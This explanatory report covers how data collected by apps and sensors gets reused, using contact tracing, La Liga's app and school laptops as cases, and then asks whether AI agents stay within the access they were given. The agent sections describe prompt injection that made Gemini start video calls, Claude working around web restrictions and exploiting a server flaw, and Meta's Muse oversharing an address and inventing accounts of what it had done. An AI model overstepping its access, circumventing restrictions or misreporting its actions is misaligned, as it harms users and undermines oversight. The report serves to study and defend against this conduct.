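Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020, the minister in charge assured parliament that "This data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). The phone deleted records after 25 days, and the health ministry would see them only if the user tested positive. By then, about 1.5 million people had voluntarily downloaded the app. The app had just begun to collect their national identity numbers, which was a small example of scope creep.

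In January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021) answered on behalf of the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) admitted that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance. Malay Mail (2021) reported that police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. The minister's assurance had therefore been wrong from the start, because it described what the government intended and did not limit police powers.

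The government acknowledged its error within days, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website. In February it introduced a law, described in MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Public agencies could use identifiable data only for contact tracing, except when investigating or prosecuting seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. These limits applied regardless of any other law. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The law did not stop agencies from using aggregated or de-identified data for research.

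As opposition leader, Singh (2021) argued in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* that police already had cameras, witnesses and seized phones, and might gain little from contact data. He preferred to limit use of the data to contact tracing, but his party supported the bill because it narrowed existing police powers. He reported that some residents would have accepted police use for serious crimes if the government had told them at the beginning.

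The law required agencies to delete the data once the pandemic was over. They did so by 1 February 2024, except for data connected with a murder in May 2020. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

Western Australia's SafeWA app recorded visits to venues when people scanned a code at the entrance. Morris and Bunn (2023), in *When Trust Fails Purpose*, recount that the state government promised to keep records for 28 days and not use them "for any other purpose". The app launched on 25 November 2020. From 5 December, people had to record their visits to certain venues, in the app or another register. Those who didn't risked a A$50,000 fine or a year in prison. On 12 December, someone murdered a former motorcycle gang leader at a motorsport venue. Police obtained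 an order for the data two days later and received records of 1,639 check-ins.

By the end of May, police had sought SafeWA data seven times. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the health department complied three times. One of the investigations was into an assault that left someone with a cut lip. Years earlier, Shilton and Estrin's *Participatory Sensing and New Challenges to U.S. Privacy Policy* had warned that large location databases open to subpoena could become evidence in minor disputes. The app's privacy policy mentioned disclosure to law enforcement, but the public announcements did not.

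During an audit in March 2021, the health department told the state's auditor that police had accessed check-in data. The government asked police to stop, but they refused because the access was lawful, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. In June, Parliament took three days to pass a law barring the use of check-in data for general criminal investigations, including data recorded since December. The police commissioner was in an awkward position throughout because, as emergency coordinator, he had also issued the order that made check-ins compulsory.

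Contact tracers also used transport card records, border passes and security camera footage, which had been collected for other purposes. The auditor found that the health department had not told the public enough about this. The Western Australian Auditor General's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing System* (2022) followed up by examining the security of PHOCUS, the system that combined information about each case.

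When Australia launched its national app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020, an emergency order made it a crime to use the data for almost anything except contact tracing and overrode other Australian laws. Parliament replaced the order with a statute the following month. Morris and Bunn argue that Western Australia could have had similar protection from the beginning, because the state later passed its own law quickly. However, COVIDSafe recorded who had been near whom but not where, so police may have had less reason to want its data.

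It is hard to tell how much these episodes damaged trust. Enrolment in TraceTogether rose from 78% to more than 80% in the month after the disclosure, and a news report that Morris and Bunn cite found SafeWA check-ins unaffected. But these figures may not reflect trust, because Western Australians had to register and Singapore had tied the easing of restrictions to 70% enrolment. Singh had also heard of people who used TraceTogether to enter a building and then turned off Bluetooth, which enrolment figures would not show.

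### A football app that listened for matches

The official app of La Liga, Spain's top football league, gave fans information about its competitions. In June 2018, an update let the app use the phone's microphone and location to find bars showing matches without a licence. Users had to tick a box that explained this purpose and accept the phone's own permission prompts. La Liga later said it would turn on the microphone only during its teams' matches, and that the phone would convert the sound into a code that nobody could turn back into audio. If the code matched a broadcast, La Liga would know the phone was near a screen showing that match.

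*SAN 5864/2021* (2021), a judgment of Spain's national court, the Audiencia Nacional, describes an app that could record through users' microphones while running in the background. The users had agreed, but each later recording began without any action by them, so the app was taking control of their microphones. An icon appeared when the app checked the phone's location, but not when it used the microphone. The government's lawyer added that only 50,000 of the more than four million people who had downloaded the app would have the function activated, and that nobody knew which ones.

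La Liga suspended the function a day after launch, following critical news reports, but evidently resumed it. In June 2019, the Spanish data protection agency fined it €250,000 for a lack of transparency. La Liga called the fine "unjust, unfounded and disproportionate", as Martin (2019) reported for Reuters. In July, La Liga told the agency that it had ended the function when the football season finished.

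The national court upheld the fine in 2021, but the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) annulled it in *Sentencia 1263/2024* (2024). The judges found that La Liga had given users all the information that European law expressly required when they installed the app. They also accepted that people forget what they agreed to, and ruled that the agency may require an alert every time an app turns on the microphone. But they held that the agency could not fine La Liga for breaking a requirement that nobody could reasonably have predicted, and should first have ordered it to add the alert.

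An agent that turned on the microphone without being asked would be in much the same position, except that, in Spain, its provider could no longer call such a requirement unforeseeable. An alert also interrupts people less than a permission prompt, because they don't have to answer it. An alert would not have prevented the first recording in a fan's living room, but it might have prompted the fan to turn the function off before the second.

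Neither judgment found that La Liga had used the sound for anything except detecting broadcasts. But the app's purpose had changed, since people who had installed it to follow football were now helping La Liga inspect bars.

### Laptops that photographed pupils at home

The Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its high school pupils laptops with software for finding lost or stolen machines. The software could take webcam photographs and screenshots remotely. In 2010, a family sued the district over a photograph of their son at home. Officials denied acting illegally but admitted that they had not properly notified parents, according to Security Magazine (2010).

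A law firm hired by the district found 30,564 webcam photographs and 27,428 screenshots on the district's systems (eWeek, *Lower Merion Lacked Proper Policies in Webcam Case, Report Says*). According to the firm's report, Ballard Spahr (2010), staff periodically deleted images to make the server run better, so the software had probably taken more. More than a fifth of the surviving images came from five or six cases in which staff had left tracking on for too long, according to figures in THE Journal's *'Overzealous and Questionable' Use of Technology in Laptop Spying Case* (2010).

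The firm found no evidence that staff had used the software to spy on pupils. But the firm worked for the district, and it reported that no forensic method could determine how often anyone had viewed the images on the server. A reliable access log would have made the finding more convincing. According to eSchool News' *No spying in Pa. school laptops case* (2010), the firm recommended banning remote webcam activation on pupils' computers.

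According to the firm, the cameras collected pictures of home life because staff forgot to turn the tracking off, not because anyone chose a new purpose. An agent told to listen for a rare bird could also keep listening for too long if the request had no end time. Automatic expiry after an hour would have prevented most of the images in the cases where tracking ran too long, and staff could still have renewed a genuine search.

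### Game scans and earthquake alerts

In 2020, Niantic began inviting Pokémon Go players to film statues, murals and other landmarks for in-game rewards. It said the scans would help it build 3D maps for augmented reality, which places digital objects in a camera's view of the real world. In November 2024, Niantic announced that it was using players' scans to build a "large geospatial model", an AI model meant to interpret physical places, with possible uses in robotics and smart glasses. After news reports suggested that everyone who played had been training AI, Niantic replied that scanning was optional and that just walking around with the game did not contribute.

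This is a less clear case of secondary use than the others. Mapping was the stated purpose from the beginning, and players chose each place they filmed. But few people who scanned a statue for a game would have expected to help a robot find its way. The recipient also changed in 2025, when Niantic sold its games to Scopely and moved its mapping technology into a new business, Niantic Spatial. A purpose as broad as "building maps" can cover many uses and still apply after a change of owner.

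Android's earthquake alerts also rely on very many people, most of whom never deliberately chose to take part. When a phone is lying still, its motion sensor can detect the first tremors of an earthquake. The phone then sends Google a signal with an approximate location, and Google's server checks whether other nearby phones have sent similar signals. If they have, it warns people farther away before the strongest shaking reaches them. The system began in 2020 and is on by default in many countries, though owners can turn it off.

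This is a poor arrangement by the consent standards of participatory sensing, but it has no publicly known secondary use. One likely reason is that the phone analyses the movement itself and sends very little, so the data is of little value to police or advertisers. The purpose is also narrow enough that any new use would be obvious to the engineers who had to build it. However, outsiders can't inspect Google's servers, so the lack of a known secondary use is only weak evidence that the purpose hasn't changed.

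### Purpose limitation in European law

The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The organisation must decide on these purposes by the time it collects the data. European regulators advised in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague, which should prevent an agent's provider from covering every future use with one broad sentence.

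Using data for a new purpose may still be lawful if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR lists five things to consider: the link between the purposes, the setting in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption.

Suppose the walker's provider wants to train a model on the bird recording. If the model identifies birds, the new purpose is close to the original one and the consequences for the walker are probably small. Training a speech recogniser would be much harder to justify, because the walker did not expect to supply speech and the clip might contain a stranger's voice. The provider could ask for new consent instead. In either case, it must tell the walker about the new purpose before training begins, and it needs a legal basis for the training.

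European regulators accepted in December 2024 that a company may sometimes train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of its "legitimate interests", if the training is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh those interests. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would write this legal basis for AI development into the GDPR and give people an unconditional right to object. That right would help people who learned of the training in time, but the data of anyone who never opened the settings would probably be used.

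Purpose limitation also has an exception that matters for the contact-tracing cases. A national law can authorise a new use of data to investigate crime, if the law is necessary and proportionate. An app provider in Europe could therefore keep its own promise about how it uses recordings and still have to give them to police.

### Consent to access a phone

A separate rule, Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before it stores information on someone's device or accesses information already there, even if the information is not personal. People know the rule mainly from cookie banners, but European regulators interpret it broadly enough to include information that a phone's sensors produce.

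The rule has an exception for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested. Recording a bird the walker has asked about should qualify, but recording it for training would not, because the agent can name the bird without training on the clip. A provider that wanted the clip for both purposes would need consent for training before it turned on the microphone. If it thought of training only after receiving the clip, the GDPR's compatibility test would matter more, because it would already have accessed the phone.

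The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would move the rule for personal data on individuals' devices into the GDPR. Consent would remain the starting point, and access for a service the user had requested would remain exempt. New exemptions would cover a company's own audience statistics and the security of a service or device. None of these exemptions mentions AI training. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can take effect, and they can change its wording.

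### Orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to use data only for its original purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against unfair or deceptive practices, including broken privacy promises. If an agent's provider told users that it would use recordings only to answer their requests and then trained a model on them, the FTC could treat this as deception. The agency warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training could also break the law. A provider that clearly disclosed the training from the start would be much less likely to face FTC action.

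The FTC's orders can require more than the general law does. In January 2024, it acted against X-Mode Social, a data broker that had gathered location data through phone apps. The FTC alleged that people had not been fully informed about who would receive their data, including government contractors working on national security. The order barred the company from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics and places of worship. It also required the company to check that its suppliers had obtained consent. The company had to delete its earlier location data and anything derived from it unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous.

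An earlier case involved recordings more like those an agent makes. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that its Alexa voice assistant had kept children's recordings for too long and had not fully honoured deletion requests. The order prohibits Amazon from using voice recordings or location data to create or improve products after a user has asked Amazon to delete them. The walker would want the same from any provider, but an FTC order binds only the company it names.

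### What limited later uses

Not collecting data was the strongest protection against its reuse. TraceTogether never recorded GPS positions, so police could not obtain a map of anyone's movements from it, whatever the law allowed. La Liga's app would have protected conversations in the same way if it converted sound into codes as described. But an update can make an app collect more data. TraceTogether began collecting identity numbers, and La Liga added use of the microphone to an app that fans already had.

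Early deletion limits how far back a later user of the data can look. It did little in the Western Australian murder case, because police requested the check-ins two days after the crime. It would have protected people whose visits were more than 28 days old, unless the health department had kept their records as part of a COVID-19 case. Gemini's default retention period is 18 months, about twenty times as long, which would give police or a new owner a much fuller history of someone's requests.

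A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

Statutes worked after promises had failed because they overrode the powers that police were using. Both contact-tracing promises came from governments, which could then change the law. A company that promises to use a bird recording only to identify the bird cannot change the law, so it would have to comply with a valid court order for any copy it had kept. It could at least say so when it makes the promise, which neither government did clearly in its public announcements.

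## Whether an agent stays within the access it was given

Permissions are supposed to control whether an agent makes a recording at all, while rules about later use matter only once the recording exists. Permissions work only if the agent respects them or something else enforces them. An agent can overstep because an outsider has misled it or because it misjudges what its user wants.

### Video calls that nobody asked for

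In 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach showed that text Gemini reads for its user could lead it to start a video call on the user's phone. Google strengthened Gemini's defences, but in June 2026 Or Yair of SafeBreach published a way around them, and the test phone again joined a call and streamed video. Android's permissions did little to prevent this, because a video-calling app normally already has access to the camera.

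According to The Hacker News, the second attack could also open internet-connected windows in the victim's home, save a false fact in Gemini's memory, and schedule a task to read the victim's recent messages every evening. The recurring task is the most worrying of these for anyone whose agent can use a microphone. Someone might notice an unexpected call and hang up, but an agent told to record every evening would need no further contact with the attacker.

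Google fixed both weaknesses, and nobody has found evidence that criminals used them. SafeBreach reported the second one in August 2025, and Google confirmed its fix that November, months before the research became public. The fix was on Google's servers, so phone owners did not have to update anything. Users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications, but then it can't reply to them.

The OECD's public database entry *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* classifies the vulnerability as an "AI incident", partly because the attack worked in demonstrations. Totals from such databases can therefore include attacks that never harmed anyone.

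### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead 13 AI models. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of something the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. About 3.2% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded.

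The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools directly were the easiest to mislead, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than average when operating a screen, at 16.2%.

These figures understate the risk to someone whose microphone an agent can use, since that person would object to a secret recording even if the agent mentioned it afterwards. Counting every harmful action, whether or not the agent hid it, raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to about 16%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

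The competition also gave attackers advantages they would rarely have in real life. They could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to succeed.

But the 0.5% success rate is an average that includes many clumsy attempts. When the organisers repeated attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who tested a message privately before sending it to thousands of people could therefore succeed far more often.

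The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The organisers also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Greater ability does not guarantee better resistance. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science test, but attacks on it succeeded only about half as often.

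### A keyboard sale in Toronto

Evidence about agents' own misjudgement is more limited, and it concerns data and actions rather than sensors. Some of it is about Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in the United States on 22 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of what happened to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace.

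Muse answered a buyer, agreed on a price and sent him Robb's address in Toronto. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and did not know about the sale. The buyer gave up after 20 minutes.

Robb said he had entered the address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta replied that he was looking into the case. Singleton added that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood pointed out that Singleton's reply did not settle whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one Robb had given.

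The second explanation now seems more likely. In October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reported that Robb thought a standing permission to reply to Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the visit. He had expected Muse to ask again before anyone came to his building.

If so, Muse may have stayed within its permission and still done something its user would have refused. Permission to reply to buyers did not limit what the replies could contain, just as an Android microphone permission does not limit how a recording is used. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Meta says Muse usually asks for permission. That describes how the model tends to behave, and a user who needs to be asked every time would want a firmer assurance.

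### Private messages that Muse mentioned

Two days after the address story, Haslam (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, covered a complaint by Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., that Muse had referred to confidential messages it had no permission to see. Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, denied that Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent.

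Software developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether Muse could have done so by adding test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox. The code tried to open the database where the Mac keeps its messages, and macOS refused because the owner had not granted "Full Disk Access". When the code tried to go through another app that already had this access, macOS displayed a prompt, which Aten would probably have noticed.

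Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly does not read the database without permission, but could not establish what had happened on Aten's computer. Muse made this harder by inventing a story about reading Aten's notifications. Its statement in the Toronto case that "I never asked for consent" is also weak evidence, because Muse can invent accounts of its own behavior.

macOS protected the messages, so an outsider could test Meta's denial. Robb had given his address to Muse himself, which left the operating system with nothing to block. To keep the address private, something would have had to check Muse's replies before they went out.

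More complaints appeared in November, this time from Meta's own employees. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on internal posts in which employees said Muse had read chats on the encrypted messaging service Signal, posted bank balances and invented purchases. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, Ma (2026) reports that one employee said Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer her sister's Signal message. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but not from software on either phone that can read the screen or notifications.

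Meta called these incidents isolated, and they may be, since people had downloaded Muse three million times within its first week or so. But complaints are a poor measure of how often an agent exceeds its access. The employee learned that Muse had read the message only because it sent her a reminder. A user whose agent read the same message but sent no reminder would have no reason to complain.

### Restrictions that Claude worked around

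Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites during tests and use by Anthropic's staff. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it. It obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In a different kind of error, it sent an invented tip to a police department through an online form.

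Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often Claude behaved this way. Its staff had also searched for such behaviour deliberately. The report is good evidence that a capable model sometimes tries to get around a restriction, but it can't show how often this happens.

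In the case most relevant to sensors, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Similarly, a phone agent limited to ten seconds of audio could record a longer video with sound, unless the phone applied the limit to the microphone itself, regardless of which tool opened it.

Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but it was not a hard test because the tools' developers could already study those cases.

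### Tests on phone screenshots

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents*, tested whether models notice when a task involves private information. Their benchmark, SAPA-Bench, has 7,138 scenarios from 50 popular apps. Each combines a screenshot with an instruction, such as entering a password, and the model should warn the user and ask for confirmation before continuing. The researchers tested seven models in August 2025 or earlier, with no hint about privacy, a subtle hint or an explicit one:

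| Model | Scenarios it recognised as private | Warning score: no hint | Subtle hint | Explicit hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 15.6 | 29.4 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 79.7% | 16.7 | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 18.8 | 27.4 | 67.1 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 35.8% | 14.9 | 28.7 | 51.7 |
| Show-UI | 34.2% | 15.6 | 23.7 | 18.8 |
| SpiritSight | 32.8% | 21.6 | 27.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.4% | 11.8 | 22.7 | 40.2 |

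GPT-4o recognised four in five scenarios as private but, without a hint, gave a suitable warning in fewer than one in six, so recognising that something is private evidently does not make a model stop and ask.

Every scenario in the test involves private information, so a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score, even though constant warnings would make it impractical to use. LLaVA-NeXT may have benefited from this. It marked about 80% of scenarios as private whether their sensitivity was low, medium or high, but identified the type of information correctly only 2.6% of the time. The test may also have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote the instructions and reference answers, though human reviewers checked them.

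An explicit hint more than tripled the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini on SAPA-Bench, but the benchmark can't show how many needless warnings the hint would cause in ordinary tasks. In the 2026 experiment with artificial permission prompts, which did measure excessive caution, a firm instruction also made agents refuse most of the access they needed.

SAPA-Bench covers location sharing and device permissions, but it tests whether agents warn about what is on the screen, not whether they would turn on a sensor unnecessarily. Gemini recognised 91% of highly sensitive scenarios but only 56% of the least sensitive ones. This is a problem for microphone access, because a request to record in a wood looks harmless until someone nearby starts talking. The seven models tested are now old, and current ones may do much better.

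### Fifty tasks a day

Even a low error rate adds up when an agent does many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of exceeding its access in each task and does 50 independent tasks a day. The chance that it stays within its access on all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one breach in a day is about 39%. Over a week of 350 tasks, the chance is 97%.

Better models reduce the risk of overstepping, but the improvement has to be very large. If an agent oversteps in 0.1% of tasks, the chance that it does so at least once falls to about 5% a day and 30% a week. To keep that chance below 5% for a whole year, the agent could overstep in no more than about one task in 356,000.

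Real tasks are not fully independent. If an agent wrongly believes that its user welcomes recordings, it may make the same mistake all day and then behave well for weeks. The breaches would be concentrated on fewer days, but the average would still be one every two days.

### When code refuses the call

The arithmetic changes if code outside the model checks each tool call and refuses any that exceed the grant. The agent may try to overstep just as often, but a refused call does not open the microphone. What still gets through depends on how much unwanted behaviour the grant rules out. In this comparison, the agent tries to overstep in 1% of its 50 daily tasks:

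| What checks the agent's calls | Breaches per task | Chance of at least one a day | Average number in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 39% | 15 |
| Code, with a broad grant that rules out half of the oversteps | 0.5% | 22% | 7.5 |
| An AI reviewer that catches 89% | 0.11% | 5% | 1.7 |
| Code, with a narrow grant that rules out 99% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.15 |

The 89% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked in its test with paid programmers, and the other rates are assumptions. An AI reviewer can do better than code that enforces a broad grant, because it can object to a call that the rules allow. But the 5% depends on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the agent's. A malicious web page might mislead both, while ordinary code applies the same limit whatever the agent has read.

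A standing Android microphone permission is close to the first row, because it allows unwanted recordings as readily as wanted ones. A grant that expires after one ten-second recording prevents far more unwanted recordings. Even then, the code that enforces the grant can't stop misuse that the grant allows, as AgentBound's tests showed, and it may have bugs.

When the code refuses an agent access to a sensor, the agent should tell the user what it could not do. Claude sometimes looked for another route after a refusal, so the code has to enforce the limit on every route to the sensor. The code can also record each refused call, so that a provider could publish how often its agent tries to exceed the access it was given.

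## People nearby who never agreed

Suppose two strangers are talking a few metres away when the walker asks about the bird. The ten-second recording picks up the song and perhaps 25 words of their conversation. The walker agreed to the recording and the agent used only the access it was given, but the strangers may not know they are being recorded. Even if they did, they would have no setting to change, because the phone's owner controls its permissions.

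### Recordings that start by mistake

Voice assistants sometimes record when nobody has asked them anything. The phone scores how closely each sound resembles the wake word and activates the assistant if the score is high enough. A low threshold catches nearly every real use of the wake word but also more sounds that only resemble it, according to *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.

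*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) measured these mistakes on 11 smart speakers. The researchers placed the speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room and played television series, news, read speech and recordings of dinner parties. Light sensors on the speakers' indicators detected each activation. The researchers replayed every suspected mistake ten times, and two reviewers excluded cases in which someone had said the wake word or a related word.

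| Wake word | Mistaken activations in 13 days of English audio | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 4 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 5 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7 hours |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

"A city" woke Siri by mistake, and "commuter" woke a speaker set to respond to "Computer". The major companies also checked for the wake word on their servers. For most wake words, these checks let through about half of the mistaken activations, though Microsoft's stopped nearly all of Cortana's. An Amazon Echo uploaded one or two seconds of sound even when the server rejected the activation, and could upload ten seconds or more when the server accepted it.

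These rates come from speakers placed beside a television that played continuously. *When Speakers Are All Ears* describes a similar experiment, which used 134 hours of television and found cases of 0.95 mistaken activations an hour. Both experiments are several years old, and a phone in a pocket picks up less sound than a speaker on a shelf.

The more recent paper *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) examined 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,309 (36%) unintentional. The data includes only occasions when the assistant woke up, so it doesn't give a comparable rate or show how many mistakes a phone makes in a day.

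The three researchers, who work for Samsung, also tested software that learns from users' reactions, such as saying "stop". At one setting it caught 41% of the unintentional activations, compared with 25% without the learning. It runs after the assistant has transcribed the speech, so it can prevent an unwanted answer but not the recording. A stranger who walks past also gives it no reaction to learn from.

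The European Commission's decision will require Android to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. This could cause more mistaken activations, because each detector makes its own errors. In the 2020 experiment, Google's wake words caused 23 mistaken activations. A device that had also listened for "Alexa" and "Hey Siri" could have had 132, and each assistant would have sent its recordings to a different company.

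Apple warned that the April draft would increase the risk further by letting users choose their own wake words. A company can test its wake word against ordinary speech before release, but an owner might pick a short, common word. The EDPB adds that visitors who don't know the wake word has changed may say it by accident.

Schönherr and colleagues developed a formula that ranks words by how much they sound like a given wake word. When they played the 100 words ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the smart speaker. Android could use a similar test to reject any wake word, proposed by an owner or developer, that is too easily triggered by accident. The researchers also recommend two-word wake words, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort.

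### Consent to record a conversation

US federal law and most states allow someone to record a conversation if one party to it agrees. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. If someone records a private chat with a friend, their own agreement is enough in most states, but in California the friend must agree too.

The walker is not a party to the strangers' conversation, so the recording lacks the required consent under either rule. The walker's best defence would be that these laws mostly concern deliberate recording of conversations that people reasonably expect to be private. Two people talking on a public path can expect passers-by to overhear them. The defence would be weaker if an agent listening for birds all afternoon recorded the neighbours through an open window.

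Recent lawsuits over AI note-takers, which transcribe meetings, test how these laws apply when someone else turns on the software. The people suing Otter.ai attended online meetings but had no Otter account, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*. Otter can email the other participants in advance, but this feature is off by default, eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports.

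In August 2026, a federal judge in California let the main wiretapping and privacy claims against Otter.ai go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed a claim about unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling does not establish that Otter broke the law.

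Much depends on whether the software is a tool of the person who turned it on or an outsider listening in. In a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders, another California judge applied a "capability" test, based on whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). Under this test, an agent's provider that could train its models on the walker's recording might count as an outsider even if it never did so.

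The law is unsettled. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, observed in May that courts had ruled for both plaintiffs and defendants. Barnes & Thornburg, another firm, considers a suit against the note-taker Granola stronger on notice than one against Otter, because Otter sends a visible participant into the meeting. A phone recording birdsong gives strangers no comparable sign that it may be recording them too.

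The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls people who set off an assistant without knowing it "accidental users". It considers an accidental activation highly unlikely to count as valid consent. If a provider learns that it has recorded someone by accident, it must delete the data or have another legal basis for each use of it. But many accidental recordings sound like ordinary requests, so a provider may keep them without noticing the mistake.

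The walker started the recording deliberately, so the strangers near the bird are not accidental users. For people like them, the EDPB recommends that providers filter out background noise and voices other than the user's wherever possible, but it had in mind assistants that need only the user's voice. An agent recording a bird would have to keep the background sound and remove every voice.

### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

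Meta's camera glasses show what can happen to bystanders' data. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Kenya were reviewing wearers' footage to train Meta's AI. One worker told them, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies" (Fortune, 2026).

Some of the people in the footage had not chosen to use the glasses. One worker described a man who left his glasses on a bedside table and walked out. His wife then came in and changed her clothes (Futurism's *Reality Check*). Workers also said that the automatic blurring often failed, leaving faces and bank cards visible (Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers*).

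Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that footage "stays on the user's device" unless the wearer shares it with Meta or other people. When wearers share it with Meta AI, contractors sometimes review it to improve the service, and Meta takes steps to filter out identifying information. The Decoder points out that the AI assistant has to process speech, images and sometimes video to work, and that wearers can't turn this off. Even if every wearer understood all this, Meta would be relying on the wearer's choice, not on any choice made by the woman in the bedroom.

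Meta later ended its contract with Sama, the company that employed the workers, which affected 1,108 people (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*). Another company could still review similar footage. On 31 August, lawyers expanded an existing US class action to cover people who had never owned the glasses but had allegedly been recorded by them (The News International, *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them*, 2026). Two Democratic senators opened an inquiry in October (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*).

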